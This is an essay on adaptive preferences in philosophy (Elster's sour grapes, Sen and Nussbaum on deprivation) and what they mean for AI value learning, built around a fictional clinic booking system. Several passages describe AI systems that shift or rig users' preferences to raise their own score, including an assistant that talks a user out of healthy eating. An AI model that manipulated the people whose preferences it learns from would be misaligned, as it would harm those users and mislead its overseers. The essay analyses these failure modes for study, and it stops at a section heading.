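# Adaptive preferences and AI value learning: when a system removes options and then learns from the people who adjusted

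## The problem: preferences observed after an option has gone

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because of what is, or seems to be, available, and would not otherwise have. The standard example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (Colburn, 2011) describes the process as an unconscious altering of preferences in light of the options people have. Philosophers have long argued about how much weight such preferences deserve. The question now also arises for AI systems, because some of them infer what people want from their behaviour while also changing what those people can do. Such a system may learn from preferences that its own actions caused.

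In an imaginary clinic, patients book through an automated system. Ana can see a doctor in person or use a chat service, and she usually books the doctor. Then the system closes in-person booking, so Ana uses the chat service, the only option left. Some months later, she says on a questionnaire that she prefers chat. The system counts her answer, along with many like it, and leaves in-person booking closed.

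### What a choice shows about a preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats a preference as a subjective comparison, of the form "Ana prefers X to Y". A preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action, so when something limits what a person can do, their choice may not show what they most prefer. Ana's option set is the set of things she can choose among at a given time. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter on economic method, gives the example of Jill, who prefers bread to a banana and a banana to an apple. The shop has run out of bread, so she takes the banana. Her ranking is the same as before, but her option set is smaller. A false belief about what is available can affect choices in the same way. A patient who wrongly thinks that in-person booking has closed will behave like one for whom it has.

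Economists call a preference revealed when they infer it from a choice, and stated when they get it by asking. Picking chat reveals a preference for chat over the doctor only if Ana could have picked the doctor. After the closure she cannot, so a hundred chat bookings do not show which of the two she prefers. A strict theory of revealed preference defines preference by choice, so it oddly implies that she no longer has any preference between them. The chapter counts this as one of the two main objections to the theory, and it is a good one, since Ana can obviously have a view about a doctor she cannot book.

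Asking Ana what she prefers has problems too. We can treat her answer as an introspective report or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, as another piece of behaviour, which a wish for privacy or status may influence. If she says "I prefer chat", we also don't know whether she is comparing it with a doctor tomorrow, a doctor in six weeks, or no care at all. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research in which people form their preferences on the spot, influenced by framing and comparison, and conclude that measuring a preference already affects how it forms.

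### How a machine learns what people want

Someone has to turn a preference into numbers before a machine can act on it. A reward function does this by giving each outcome a number that represents how much a person values it. A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or statements and acts on what it infers.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the idea formally as a game between a person and a robot. The person's reward function scores both players, but only the person knows its parameter, θ. In the paper's small example, the two make paperclips and staples. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, the robot estimates θ from that choice, and then the robot makes either fifty of each kind or ninety of one.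 In Ana's case, visits and chats replace paperclips and staples, and the booking system has to estimate her θ.

People do not always pick what they like best, so learners usually allow for noise. The common assumption goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write it as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing c, E[U(c)] is the value the person expects from it, and β sets how reliably she picks the option she expects to be best. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks that option. Researchers apply the same rule to the stated comparisons used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for fitting chatbots to people's judgements. The probabilities have to add up to one over some set of options, so the learner needs a list of what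 Ana could have chosen as well as a record of what she chose.

### The argument in four steps

A disruption is an act by an AI system that removes, interrupts or makes costly something people could do before. Closing in-person booking is one. The worry about Ana's clinic runs as follows:

1. The system can remove options.
2. People adjust to the loss.
3. The system learns from the people who have adjusted.
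4. It acts on what it has learned.

A booking system can easily remove options by no longer showing them. The formal game defined by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allows this, because the robot's actions help determine the next state of the world and the definition does not rule out states that leave the person with fewer useful moves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum for the claim that preferences adapt to what is available, and list drift, learning, reflection and deliberate choice as other ways preferences change. But people can also want an option more after losing it, so the argument needs psychological evidence about how often people adjust, and by how much.

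The learning step turns on dates. A system that fitted its model of Ana before the closure and then stopped would avoid the problem, at the price of going stale. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a personal assistant that keeps updating instead. In each round its estimate M of the user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the values V that she holds now:

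M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t)

With λ = 0.1, the weight on the estimate from before the closure falls below a tenth after 22 rounds. By then the model retains little of what it learned when Ana was booking doctors, and the update rule has worked exactly as its designers intended. Tomašev and colleagues mostly worry about nearly the opposite problem, in which an assistant pulls its users back towards an outdated picture of themselves. In their equations, the assistant influences people only through that pull, never by removing an option.

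A system that acts on the estimate may keep the option closed, or close another and start the sequence again. But no step guarantees the next. People may refuse to adjust, and a system that learns from people who have adjusted may still follow a rule that keeps appointments with a human available, whatever the questionnaire results.

### Three histories behind one answer

Suppose the system does close in-person booking and later hears "chat" from Ana. At least three quite different things may have happened.

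She may still want the doctor. She may have booked chats because she needed care, and taken the questionnaire to be asking about the services on offer. In that case, the system has misread a preference that never changed. Comparing her answers from before and after the closure would be of limited help, because people give different answers to the same question even when no option has been taken away. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and showed them the same six cases twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, responses to an identical case changed around 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often where the trade-offs were harder. Choosing which stranger gets a transplant differs from choosing one's own appointments, so the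 figures do not transfer to the clinic, but a changed answer is still weak evidence of a changed mind. Keswani and colleagues also found that choices alone are a poor guide to why people change.

Ana may instead have come to prefer chat to a visit, and the system may have read her preference correctly. Perhaps she found out that chat saves her two bus rides, which looks like ordinary learning, or perhaps she talked herself into being content with what was left. The booking record would be the same either way. In both cases the system has made no factual error, so better inference cannot fix whatever is wrong. An objection would have to concern how the preference came about or what the system should be allowed to do based on it.

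The remaining possibility is that the system closes in-person booking because its objective gives it a higher score when patients come to prefer chat. This requires neither malice nor a written plan. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raises her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence when every policy that is best by that objective changes how the person's reward function develops, compared with the system doing nothing. A system can therefore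 change Ana's preferences as a side effect without having such an incentive. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that personal assistants might similarly gain from making their users' preferences more predictable.

This problem is easily confused with a different kind of steering. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) imagine a child who settles on a career by asking one parent. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Success as a banker is worth 10 to the child and success as a doctor is worth 1, so a child who wants to maximise reward asks the mother. They call such a learning process riggable, because what the learner can expect to learn depends on its own policy. If the parents were certain to agree, asking either one would just uncover a fact. A booking system that can survey patients before or after a closure is in the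 child's position, with Ana before the closure and Ana after it as the two parents.

Yet the child changes neither parent's mind. A system could also rig its learning by sending the questionnaire only to contented chat users. It would then benefit from misreading users' preferences, without changing Ana's.

Reopening in-person booking, and making sure Ana knows, would help show whether the system misread her preferences or they changed. If she goes straight back to the doctor, the system probably misread her, though a preference that adapted to the closure might also adapt back. Observing Ana cannot show whether a change in her preferences improved the system's score. That requires examining the system's objective and which policies score best by it.

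### Preferring chat and endorsing the closure

A person endorses a disruption if they prefer the disrupted state to having the option restored. Ana endorses the closure if she would rather the clinic stayed as it is than have in-person booking back. Her questionnaire answer does not show this, because it ranks two services rather than two sets of options. She may like chat better for nearly everything and still want to be able to see a doctor if she finds a lump. Kanwal and Tran mention economic models in which people have preferences over whole menus of options, for instance because a menu contains a temptation.

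The same definition fits a learned reward function, which counts as endorsing the closure when it assigns a higher reward to leaving the clinic closed than to reopening it. A designer can get this result from "Ana prefers chat" by assuming that a set of options is worth exactly as much as its best option. Restoring an option she would not pick then adds no value, so if reopening the clinic has any cost, leaving it closed scores higher. The assumption is about the value of having options, which Ana never told the system anything about.

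### What a fixed preference leaves out

Much of the theory behind value learning takes preferences as fixed. Economists commonly assume that preferences are stable and "given" before anyone chooses, and *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* defends this assumption mainly because it keeps the theory usable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include the same assumption in the definition of their game, where θ is a "static" parameter that is drawn once at the start, and only the state of the world changes afterwards.

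Ana used to book the doctor and now says she prefers chat. A learner of this kind, which has a single θ for the whole period, can attribute the difference to noise, changed circumstances, or better information about what she wanted all along. It cannot represent that her wants changed, or that the closure caused the change. It therefore records her preference for chat as one the system discovered, although the system caused it.

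Assuming a fixed θ is often harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it reasonable when a system deals with people only over fairly short periods. Sometimes an apparent change in preference is a person finding out what she liked all along, which a fixed θ can accommodate. A clinic that closes a service and surveys its patients months later is a harder case. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that learns by trial and error to maximise reward can come to exploit shifts in its users' preferences, as it can any other regularity in its environment, even if the designers left those shifts out of their model.

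Their own model lets θ change. The rule that gives the next state of the world from the present state and the system's action also gives the person's next θ. The notation therefore distinguishes the three histories: θ stayed the same and the estimate was wrong; θ changed and the estimate followed it; or θ changed because the best-scoring policies are ones that change it. The notation does not determine whether the closure should be judged by the θ Ana had before it or the one she has now.

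## Elster's sour grapes: wanting less of what is out of reach

Long before anyone built a value learner, utilitarians faced the problem of whether to judge a change by the wants people had before it or the wants they have afterwards. Utilitarians hold that the best social arrangement is the one that satisfies people's wants most fully. In an essay for Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), and again in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster asked why the satisfaction of wants should be the test of justice if those wants may themselves be "shaped by a process that preempts the choice".

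Elster's fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is sure he will never get them. A utilitarian who consults his preferences would conclude that he loses nothing by being kept away from the grapes, even though his exclusion produced the preference that now seems to justify it. Elster thought the problem went beyond utilitarianism. Even John Rawls, who measured justice by people's shares of basic goods such as income, needed preferences to compare one bundle of goods with another.

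### How the want changes

The fox first comes to believe, perhaps wrongly, that the grapes are out of reach. Wanting things one cannot have is unpleasant, and Elster suggests that this discomfort then changes the want. This resembles Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people who hold conflicting thoughts tend to alter one of them to relieve the tension. For Elster, the change happens "behind my back", controlled by something like a drive rather than by a decision to want less, so the fox would explain his lack of interest by talking about the grapes and not his discomfort.

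In the clinic, Ana learns that she can no longer book a doctor and minds this for a while. Some months later, she thinks she never much liked waiting rooms. If losing the option made her dislike them, her preference for chat is adaptive in Elster's sense, even though she would give waiting rooms as her only reason.

Whether Ana's preference is adaptive depends on which options she is comparing. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She finds out that she lacks the talent to compose and chooses philosophy. She preferred philosophy to law all along, so her preference has not adapted. It becomes adaptive only if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could write great music. A fox who gives up on the grapes because he learns that they hang over a dangerous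 drop has not adapted either, since he still thinks they are sweet. Enoch concludes that clear cases of adaptive preference are harder to find than philosophers have assumed. That seems right, and it applies to questionnaires as well. Ana's answer "I prefer chat" is evidence of adaptation only if she means that she would choose chat even if the doctor were still available.

People can also become content with a situation without coming to prefer it. Enoch cites Peter Railton on patients with a permanent colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that drains the bowel into a bag. They report being happier than they had expected, and happier than patients whose colostomy is temporary, yet they would still rather live without one. A system that treated their satisfaction scores as a preference for the colostomy would be wrong.

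### Other ways in which options and wants interact

Most of the first part of Elster's essay distinguishes adaptation from similar phenomena. He calls its direct opposite counteradaptive preference, as in the saying that forbidden fruit is sweet. Someone who prefers London while living in Paris, and Paris while living in London, has wants that depend on what is available, but in a way that works against contentment. A closely related effect, which psychologists call reactance, is wanting an option more because it is restricted. Elster thought counteradaptive preferences less troubling for ethics because they do not create a conflict between a person's welfare and autonomy. They are still a problem for a theory based only on rankings. If getting the forbidden fruit would make someone stop wanting it, we cannot tell from their rankings whether they would gain anything.

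With precommitment, people restrict their options because of something they already want. Some people marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Others stay unmarried to be sure that their love is not an adaptation to being stuck. Elster doubts that a couple can have both kinds of assurance. He adds that people who restrict their own options for good reasons may later keep those reasons only because of the restriction. If Ana had asked the clinic to stop her from booking a doctor for every headache, her later satisfaction with chat could have begun as precommitment and continued as adaptation.

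Wishful thinking changes what a person believes about the situation, while adaptation changes how they value it. Elster's example is a man who does not get a promotion. If he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, he has misjudged the facts. If he decides the top job was not worth having, his preference has changed. The fable involves both, since the fox's new preference depends on a false belief about the grapes. Enoch still counts the preference as adaptive, because the fox's belief came from his wish to feel better and not from evidence about the grapes.

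Addiction also changes wants without anyone choosing the change, but an addict's craving comes from the drug's effects, not from a lack of alternatives. A chat service designed to be hard to stop using could make Ana prefer it while she was still free to see a doctor.

### Learning, and whether the change reverses

Sour grapes is hardest to distinguish from learning, because a person who has tried the new thing and found it better also ends up wanting what is available. Elster discusses Amartya Sen's example of farm workers who earn less than factory workers but still prefer to stay in the country. They see being moved to the city as a loss. Sen observed that such preferences often come from past experience, and that people who are reluctant to move may not go on disliking the city. On a natural reading, the move would be justified if the workers came to prefer the city after moving.

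Elster replies that this depends on why they came to prefer the city. If they learned what city life was like, sending them back to the country would not by itself restore their old preference. If they resigned themselves to the city, it would. If they learned, a utilitarian can give more weight to the preferences of people who know both lives. Elster imagines a policy of letting everyone try the alternatives, and remarks that people who spent every second year of their upbringing in the country would choose with more information but have less character. If they resigned themselves, people come to prefer wherever they live, so their rankings give no guidance on whether to move anyone. Elster calls this the breakdown of any utilitarianism that relies on rankings alone. A utilitarian who measures amounts of satisfaction can still compare how satisfied people would be living in the country with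 country wants and in the city with city wants, though Elster thinks this version has worse problems.

The clinic could run the same test by reopening in-person booking. If Ana still prefers chat, she probably learned something, perhaps about the bus rides. If her old preference returns, she had adapted, unless the questionnaire recorded her preferences incorrectly.

Elster did not claim that the test was exact. Addiction can be irreversible without teaching anyone anything, and people can unlearn. A preference that began as resignation may also become a settled habit after ten years, in which case it would persist after the option was restored and be mistaken for learning. The test is also hard to carry out, because whoever closed the option has to restore it.

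When the options change again, Elster thinks, a person may either adapt to the new set or be free of adaptation altogether. To tell these apart he offers a formal condition. Write x P₁ y when a person strictly prefers x to y while their option set is S₁, and x P₂ y when they do so with option set S₂. If their wants are autonomous, meaning roughly their own, there should be no x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

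The condition allows a change of options to turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but not to reverse a preference. Ana fails the condition if she prefers the doctor whenever the doctor is available and chat whenever the doctor is not. But she would also fail it if she had found out about the bus rides during the closure, so the condition is useful only once we have used some other means to rule out learning as the cause.

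### Planning one's wants, and two differences in the result

People can also deliberately reduce the tension between what they want and what they can have. Elster calls this character planning, and he has in mind the Stoics, Buddhists and followers of Spinoza, who advised people to reshape their desires. A character planner understands why they are frustrated and sets out to change what they want. They act on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have.

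Adaptation usually lowers the value of the lost option, while planning aims to raise the value of what remains. In Elster's example, a man in an imperfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he can learn to appreciate the good points of the one who accepted him. Adaptation also tends to go too far. A planner can stop once their wants fit their possibilities, but the drive behind adaptation has no such stopping point. Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne, thinks it often leaves people meeker than their circumstances require.

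Both tendencies matter to a value learner, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that Ana valued a visit to the doctor at 10 and a chat at 6 before the closure. She could deliberately make herself content by finding more to like in chat until it was also worth 10 to her. Adaptation would more likely lower the value she places on seeing the doctor. A fall to 6 would be enough to end her frustration, because chat would then be worth as much to her as a visit. If adaptation overshoots and the value of a visit falls to 4, she prefers chat by two points.

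After planning, the learner records that the patient is satisfied with chat and still thinks highly of doctors. If someone proposes reopening in-person booking, her reward function rates chat and the doctor equally. After an overshoot, it rates the doctor lower, and a clinic that could afford only one of the services would choose chat on her behalf. Yet her chats are still worth 6 to her, and her only gain is that she no longer misses what she lost.

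These are tendencies, as Elster says. Colburn warns against using them to define the difference between adaptation and planning, since a person could deliberately talk down a lost option or come to love what remains without noticing. Elster says we can generally tell the two apart only by looking at how the want formed.

### The Industrial Revolution

In Elster's fullest illustration of what is at stake, people gain options, unlike in the clinic example. He compares English life before the Industrial Revolution (x), the early industrial society that followed (y), and a society that shares the benefits of industry more widely (z). Suppose people in x rank it above both y and z. After industry arrives, people see new possibilities and rank z above y and y above x. But their wants have grown faster than their means, so people in y are less satisfied than people in x were.

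A utilitarian who judges by people's rankings gets a different answer at each date, because before the change people want to stay where they are, and afterwards they do not want to go back. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction concludes at both dates that the move from x to y made things worse.

Elster does not think this settles the question. If people in x were content only because they had adapted to having little, their contentment is a poor measure of how good their lives were, and some of the later frustration may come from having wants that are more truly their own. The example is meant to show that the same satisfaction scores can deserve different weight depending on where the wants came from. Elster does not say that frustration is good, or how much welfare should be given up for autonomy. The example also does not show that pre-industrial villagers had actually adapted, which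 would take historical evidence.

The example closely fits the clinic if it is reversed. Patients asked before the closure would reject it, and patients asked afterwards might want to keep the clinic closed. Adding up satisfaction may not help, because a closed clinic whose patients expect little could easily score higher than an open one whose patients complain about the wait.

### Freedom to do otherwise

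Sometimes we can rule out adaptation without knowing how a want formed. Elster argues that if a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that she is also free not to do it, then necessity cannot have shaped the want, though advertising or snobbery might have. He also suggests that, other things being equal, a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things that she wants to do, is free to do, and is free not to do. By this measure, a contented slave who wants only what the master allows has little freedom.

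Before the closure, a patient who chose chat when the doctor was a click away met Elster's condition. Ana, who chooses chat now, does not. She may have come to want chat for reasons unrelated to the closure, so we can't infer that her want is adaptive, but her choice is no longer evidence that it isn't.

Elster allows for another kind of evidence. Someone who wants to do many things they are not free to do evidently does not adjust their wants to fit their situation, and this makes their contentment elsewhere more credible. If Ana complains about the opening hours, the parking and the price of prescriptions, but not about the loss of in-person booking, we have some reason to believe that she does not miss it. A learner could usefully check for this pattern without restoring the removed option.

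Elster's main claim needs a qualification about time. A person's present freedom shows that present necessity is not the cause of what they want, but past necessity may still be. Suppose the clinic reopens in-person booking and Ana knows it, but she still books chats because of the low opinion of doctors she formed during the closure. She is now free to book a visit, yet the earlier lack of in-person appointments explains her preference.

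### What separates planning from adaptation?

Elster holds that adaptation threatens autonomy but that character planning is compatible with it. Both change a person's wants in response to what they cannot have, so the distinction between them matters a great deal. Colburn finds that Elster draws this distinction in three ways that do not coincide.

Elster sometimes calls adaptation a purely causal process and contrasts it with deliberately reshaping one's character. Colburn objects that deliberate planning has causes too, unless Elster means to defend the surprising view that people who reshape their characters are exempt from physical causation.

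Elsewhere Elster stresses that adaptation is unconscious, but many harmless wants also form unconsciously. Few people make a conscious effort to become hungry at lunchtime or sleepy at night. If those wants didn't count as autonomous, most of what anyone wants wouldn't either.

Elster's remaining proposal is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences (preferences about one's preferences) guide character planning. Colburn takes this proposal most seriously because it resembles Gerald Dworkin's theory that people are autonomous when they can reflect on their ordinary desires and revise them in light of higher-order ones. He challenges it with a case from Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. If her wish to be obedient wins and she stops minding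 the dishes, a higher-order preference has reshaped a lower one, which the proposal counts as character planning. Yet her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society with little room for independent women. There are also counterexamples in the other direction. Someone who is always hungry might deliberately acquire a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more, and this would be planning guided by an ordinary appetite.

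Colburn therefore starts from a different account of autonomy, in which an autonomous person decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly. She decides for herself only if her judgement is free of what he calls covert influence. An influence is covert when it explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know that it does. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. They may think they want it because ice cream is nice. If one of them learns about the frames, she may drop the desire or find her own reasons for keeping it, but either way the frames no longer fully explain what she wants.

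The fox fits Colburn's test well, because he could not go on believing that the grapes are sour while recognising that he believes it only because he cannot reach them. Hunger is different, since a person can know exactly what makes her hungry and still be just as hungry. The test thus keeps what was plausible in Elster's remark about things happening behind one's back, without counting the desire for lunch as an adaptive preference. It seems the best of the proposals so far, although, as Colburn himself says, it will not persuade anyone who rejects the idea of autonomy it relies on.

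It also suggests that clinic staff could try telling Ana that people often turn against services they have lost, and then ask her again. If her dislike of waiting rooms fades, that points to covert influence. If she keeps her preference and mentions the bus rides, the result is harder to interpret, because she may have had that reason all along or thought of it only when challenged.

### Coherence, and giving up on purpose

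In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Luc Bovens (1992) argues that sour grapes, unlike character planning, leaves a person with incoherent preferences. As Colburn explains it, a person with sour grapes changes how they rank a particular thing without reconsidering what makes things of that type desirable, whereas a planner can also revise the reasons behind the ranking. Ana would show this incoherence if she ranked chat above the doctor for herself but still believed that a physical examination catches what a chat misses, and sent her sister to a doctor for that reason.

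A value learner could look for such mismatches in its data, but it could not look for drives or hidden explanations there. David Zimmerman replied that it is a mistake to focus on the content of the preferences, and that doing so leads Bovens to overlook important variants of adaptation. Colburn agrees. Ana's case illustrates the objection if she adapts further, comes to think that examinations are mostly for show, and tells her sister so. Her preferences would then be perfectly coherent, although the closure would have affected more of them. A learner that trusted coherent preferences would therefore trust hers most once she had fully adapted.

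Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, argues that a change in preferences can compromise a person's autonomy even when it comes from within, as sour grapes does. He therefore rejects as too simple the ordinary view that people are generally responsible for preferences they build in themselves but not for those that others induce in them by hypnosis or conditioning. Self-abnegation, in which a person deliberately extinguishes their own desires because an oppressive situation leaves no hope of satisfying them, can also compromise autonomy. This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that conscious change is safe, because such a person knows what they are doing and why, and by Elster's description is planning their character.

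Colburn can accept some of this. He claims only that planning can support autonomy if the person would, on reflection, endorse the ideal they are working towards, and he leaves open whether freedom from covert influence is enough for independence. This doesn't settle the case of a patient who, after the third closure in a year, decides to stop hoping for anything from the clinic. She might well endorse that decision as the sensible way to protect herself. Zimmerman contrasts this kind of resignation with changes guided by a person's own values, but admits that the difference remains unclear.

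### When someone blocked the option on purpose

In the clinic, a person or system closed in-person booking and may have done so to make patients like chat, whereas nobody put the grapes out of the fox's reach. Elster considers rulers who benefit from their subjects' contentment, and quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who suggests that the greatest exercise of power may be to give people the desires one wants them to have. Elster is sceptical and, following Veyne, argues that rulers can produce such attitudes only when they are not trying to. Subjects become content because they find frustration intolerable, not because their contentment is convenient for the rulers.

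This may be right about attempts to work directly on people's minds, but removing an option takes no such skill. A manager who has read Elster can close the booking page and let the patients adjust their own preferences. The manager's purpose explains why the page closed, but Ana changes her mind because of her own discomfort. Elster's account of her preference and the result of his reversibility test would be the same if a flood had shut the building. Bovens's criterion does not distinguish the two cases either, because the manager is not part of Ana's ranking of services.

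By Colburn's test, the manager's purpose matters in some cases. If Ana knows booking has gone and openly resolves to make the best of chat, her preference is free of covert influence, even if the manager hoped for exactly this. But if she would drop her new preference at once on learning why the manager closed the page, the influence is covert, because the plan works only while she is ignorant of it. Publishing the plan would not necessarily change this, because Ana could read about it and still not recognise its effect on her opinion of waiting rooms. It would be different if she had asked for the change. Colburn discusses a man who fails to reshape his own wants and hands himself over to an expert in covert persuasion. Colburn counts this as character planning because the man made the decision openly.

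Enoch gives the origin of the restriction a more direct role, arguing that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice has caused them. On this view, a patient's preference against seeing doctors lacks autonomy if she formed it because the clinic wrongly shut her out. The teenager who gave up composing for want of talent has suffered no injustice, so her preference can be fully her own even if it is adaptive. Enoch's criterion separates the manager from the flood, but it does not make intention decisive. A clinic might close a service deliberately but fairly, for example to pay for an emergency ward after consulting its patients, while a careless booking system might wrong them unintentionally. Applying the criterion requires a judgement about whether the closure was just, which cannot be drawn from the patients' present preferences.

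Enoch also warns against acting too quickly when we suspect that a preference is adapted. A woman may choose a bad arrangement because it is the best one open to her, and taking it away without changing her circumstances would wrong her further. If Ana uses chat because nothing else is left, closing the chat service to free her from an adapted preference would leave her with no care.

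## Sen and Nussbaum on deprivation, and the case for respecting adapted preferences

Many people who put up with very little have never had more. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum built their accounts of adaptation around such people, most of them poor women in India. Their cases differ from those of Elster's fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, and Ana, who booked doctors before the clinic closed its booking page. Sen and Nussbaum worry less than Elster about whether a want is a person's own, and more about whether she has enough to eat, can get medical care and can leave a violent husband.

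### Satisfied and badly off

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, asks whether we can judge how well people live by how satisfied they are. He imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill. Religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made the man content with his lot, but Sen thinks nobody would say he has a high standard of living. Sen agrees that happiness is worth having, but considers it only one part of living well.

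Measuring desires instead has a similar problem, because circumstances also affect how strongly people desire things. According to Sen, people whom society has treated badly lose the courage to want what luckier people want "with easy confidence", so a missing desire may reflect only a lack of hope. Suppose one person wants a career and gets it, and another wants only to be left in peace and gets that. Both have everything they want, but Sen thinks it would be a mistake to count them as equally well off.

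In a later paper, *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Sen explains why someone might scale down her desires. If she believes nothing will change, taking pleasure in small mercies makes sense and saves her from constant disappointment. But other people are mistaken if they treat her contentment as a measure of what she has.

Satisfaction can also change while a person's ranking of the options stays the same. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen considers someone who ranks two bundles of goods in the same order in two periods, but gets more satisfaction from either bundle in one period than in the other. With invented numbers, the same thing could happen to Ana once she expects less from the clinic:

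| Ana's satisfaction with | Before the closure | After her expectations fall |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic with in-person booking | 6 | 9 |
| A clinic without it | 4 | 7 |

Ana would be two points happier with in-person booking at both dates, and she would say so if asked to compare. She had it at the first date and not at the second, yet her reported satisfaction rose from 6 to 7. A system that maximised satisfaction scores would count the closure as an improvement, although Ana never came to prefer it.

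Sen accepts desires as evidence of what people value, but he says that treating the strength of a desire as the measure of a thing's value needs much more justification. Doing so is most dangerous when we compare people. A booking system that gave the next free appointment to whoever seemed to want it most would tend to pass over patients who had learned to ask for little. It could also favor patients who are used to good care, because they may complain loudly about a small lapse.

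Low expectations can also make a person's situation worse. Sen describes a household as a group of people who gain by cooperating but have conflicting interests in how to divide the gains. The division depends partly on how each would manage if cooperation broke down, how much the family thinks each contributes, and how much weight each gives to their own well-being. A woman who thinks only of the family's welfare is therefore likely to get a smaller share, so her view of her own interests affects her well-being even though it is a poor measure of it. She may then get less education and fewer chances to earn, which weakens her position the next time the gains are divided. Sen calls this "feedback transmission".

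### Widows who did not call themselves ill

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. According to Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*, 45.6 percent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 percent of widows. None of the widows chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words. Yet widows in India tend to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen concluded that the widows expressed less dissatisfaction because they had quietly accepted their deprivation.

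The survey shows a surprising gap between the widows' answers and what we would expect from their circumstances, but not that adaptation caused the gap. A widow might have felt ill and thought it improper to complain to an interviewer, or she might have judged her health by comparison with other widows.

Later Indian research has the same difficulty. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although poorer Indians have higher mortality and lower life expectancy. Other analyses of Indian surveys find that poorer people do report worse health. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, have firmer evidence because they compared people's answers with diagnostic tests on the same people. The answers substantially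 understated how common hypertension and lung disease were. But hypertension often has no symptoms, so someone who has never had her blood pressure taken can be unaware of it without having lowered her expectations. These studies give good reason to check people's circumstances as well as their answers, but much weaker support for Sen's explanation of those answers.

### What people are able to do and be

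Sen thinks possessions are a better guide to deprivation than satisfaction is, but still the wrong measure. In his example, one poor man has more money and eats more than another, but is more undernourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Food matters because of what it lets people do and be. Sen uses "functionings" for the conditions of life that a person can achieve, such as being well nourished, and "capabilities" for the ability to achieve them.

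Ana's capability to see a doctor depends on the booking page, the bus and whether her employer will give her the morning off. A patient who can easily see a doctor but prefers chat has this capability, while Ana lacks it however content she is. We can know this without finding out what made her content. Satisfaction still matters, since Sen includes the ability to be happy among a person's capabilities.

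Lost capabilities can also show up in records even when nobody complains. In his 1987 paper, Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's average. He attributed the shortfall partly to inequalities in food and medical care.

Sen has never said which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, argues that his approach therefore cannot determine what a just society owes its members. Nobody thinks a state must guarantee everyone the capability to play basketball, so someone has to decide which capabilities it must guarantee.

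### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women near Mahabubnagar

Nussbaum develops the argument through women she met in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women who depend on men have to put up with such things. In Nussbaum's account, she lacked the idea that she had rights and that her husband was violating them. She eventually left him and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

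Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and were denied promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma did not protest any of this or even think it wrong.

In a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government information campaign reached them, they did not think they were malnourished or that their conditions were unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government, and they began to keep flies off their food. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered, "We are cleaner now." They had also become much more discontented, so anyone who judged the campaign by satisfaction scores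 might have called it a failure.

Nussbaum considers Vasanti's adaptation the shallowest, because Vasanti always knew that her marriage was bad. The others had to realise first that their situation was bad and then that they had a right to a better one. The account of the women in Andhra Pradesh has a weakness as evidence, because it relies on what they said after the campaign. Nussbaum writes only that they "apparently" had felt no anger before it.

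### Neither obeying wants nor ignoring them

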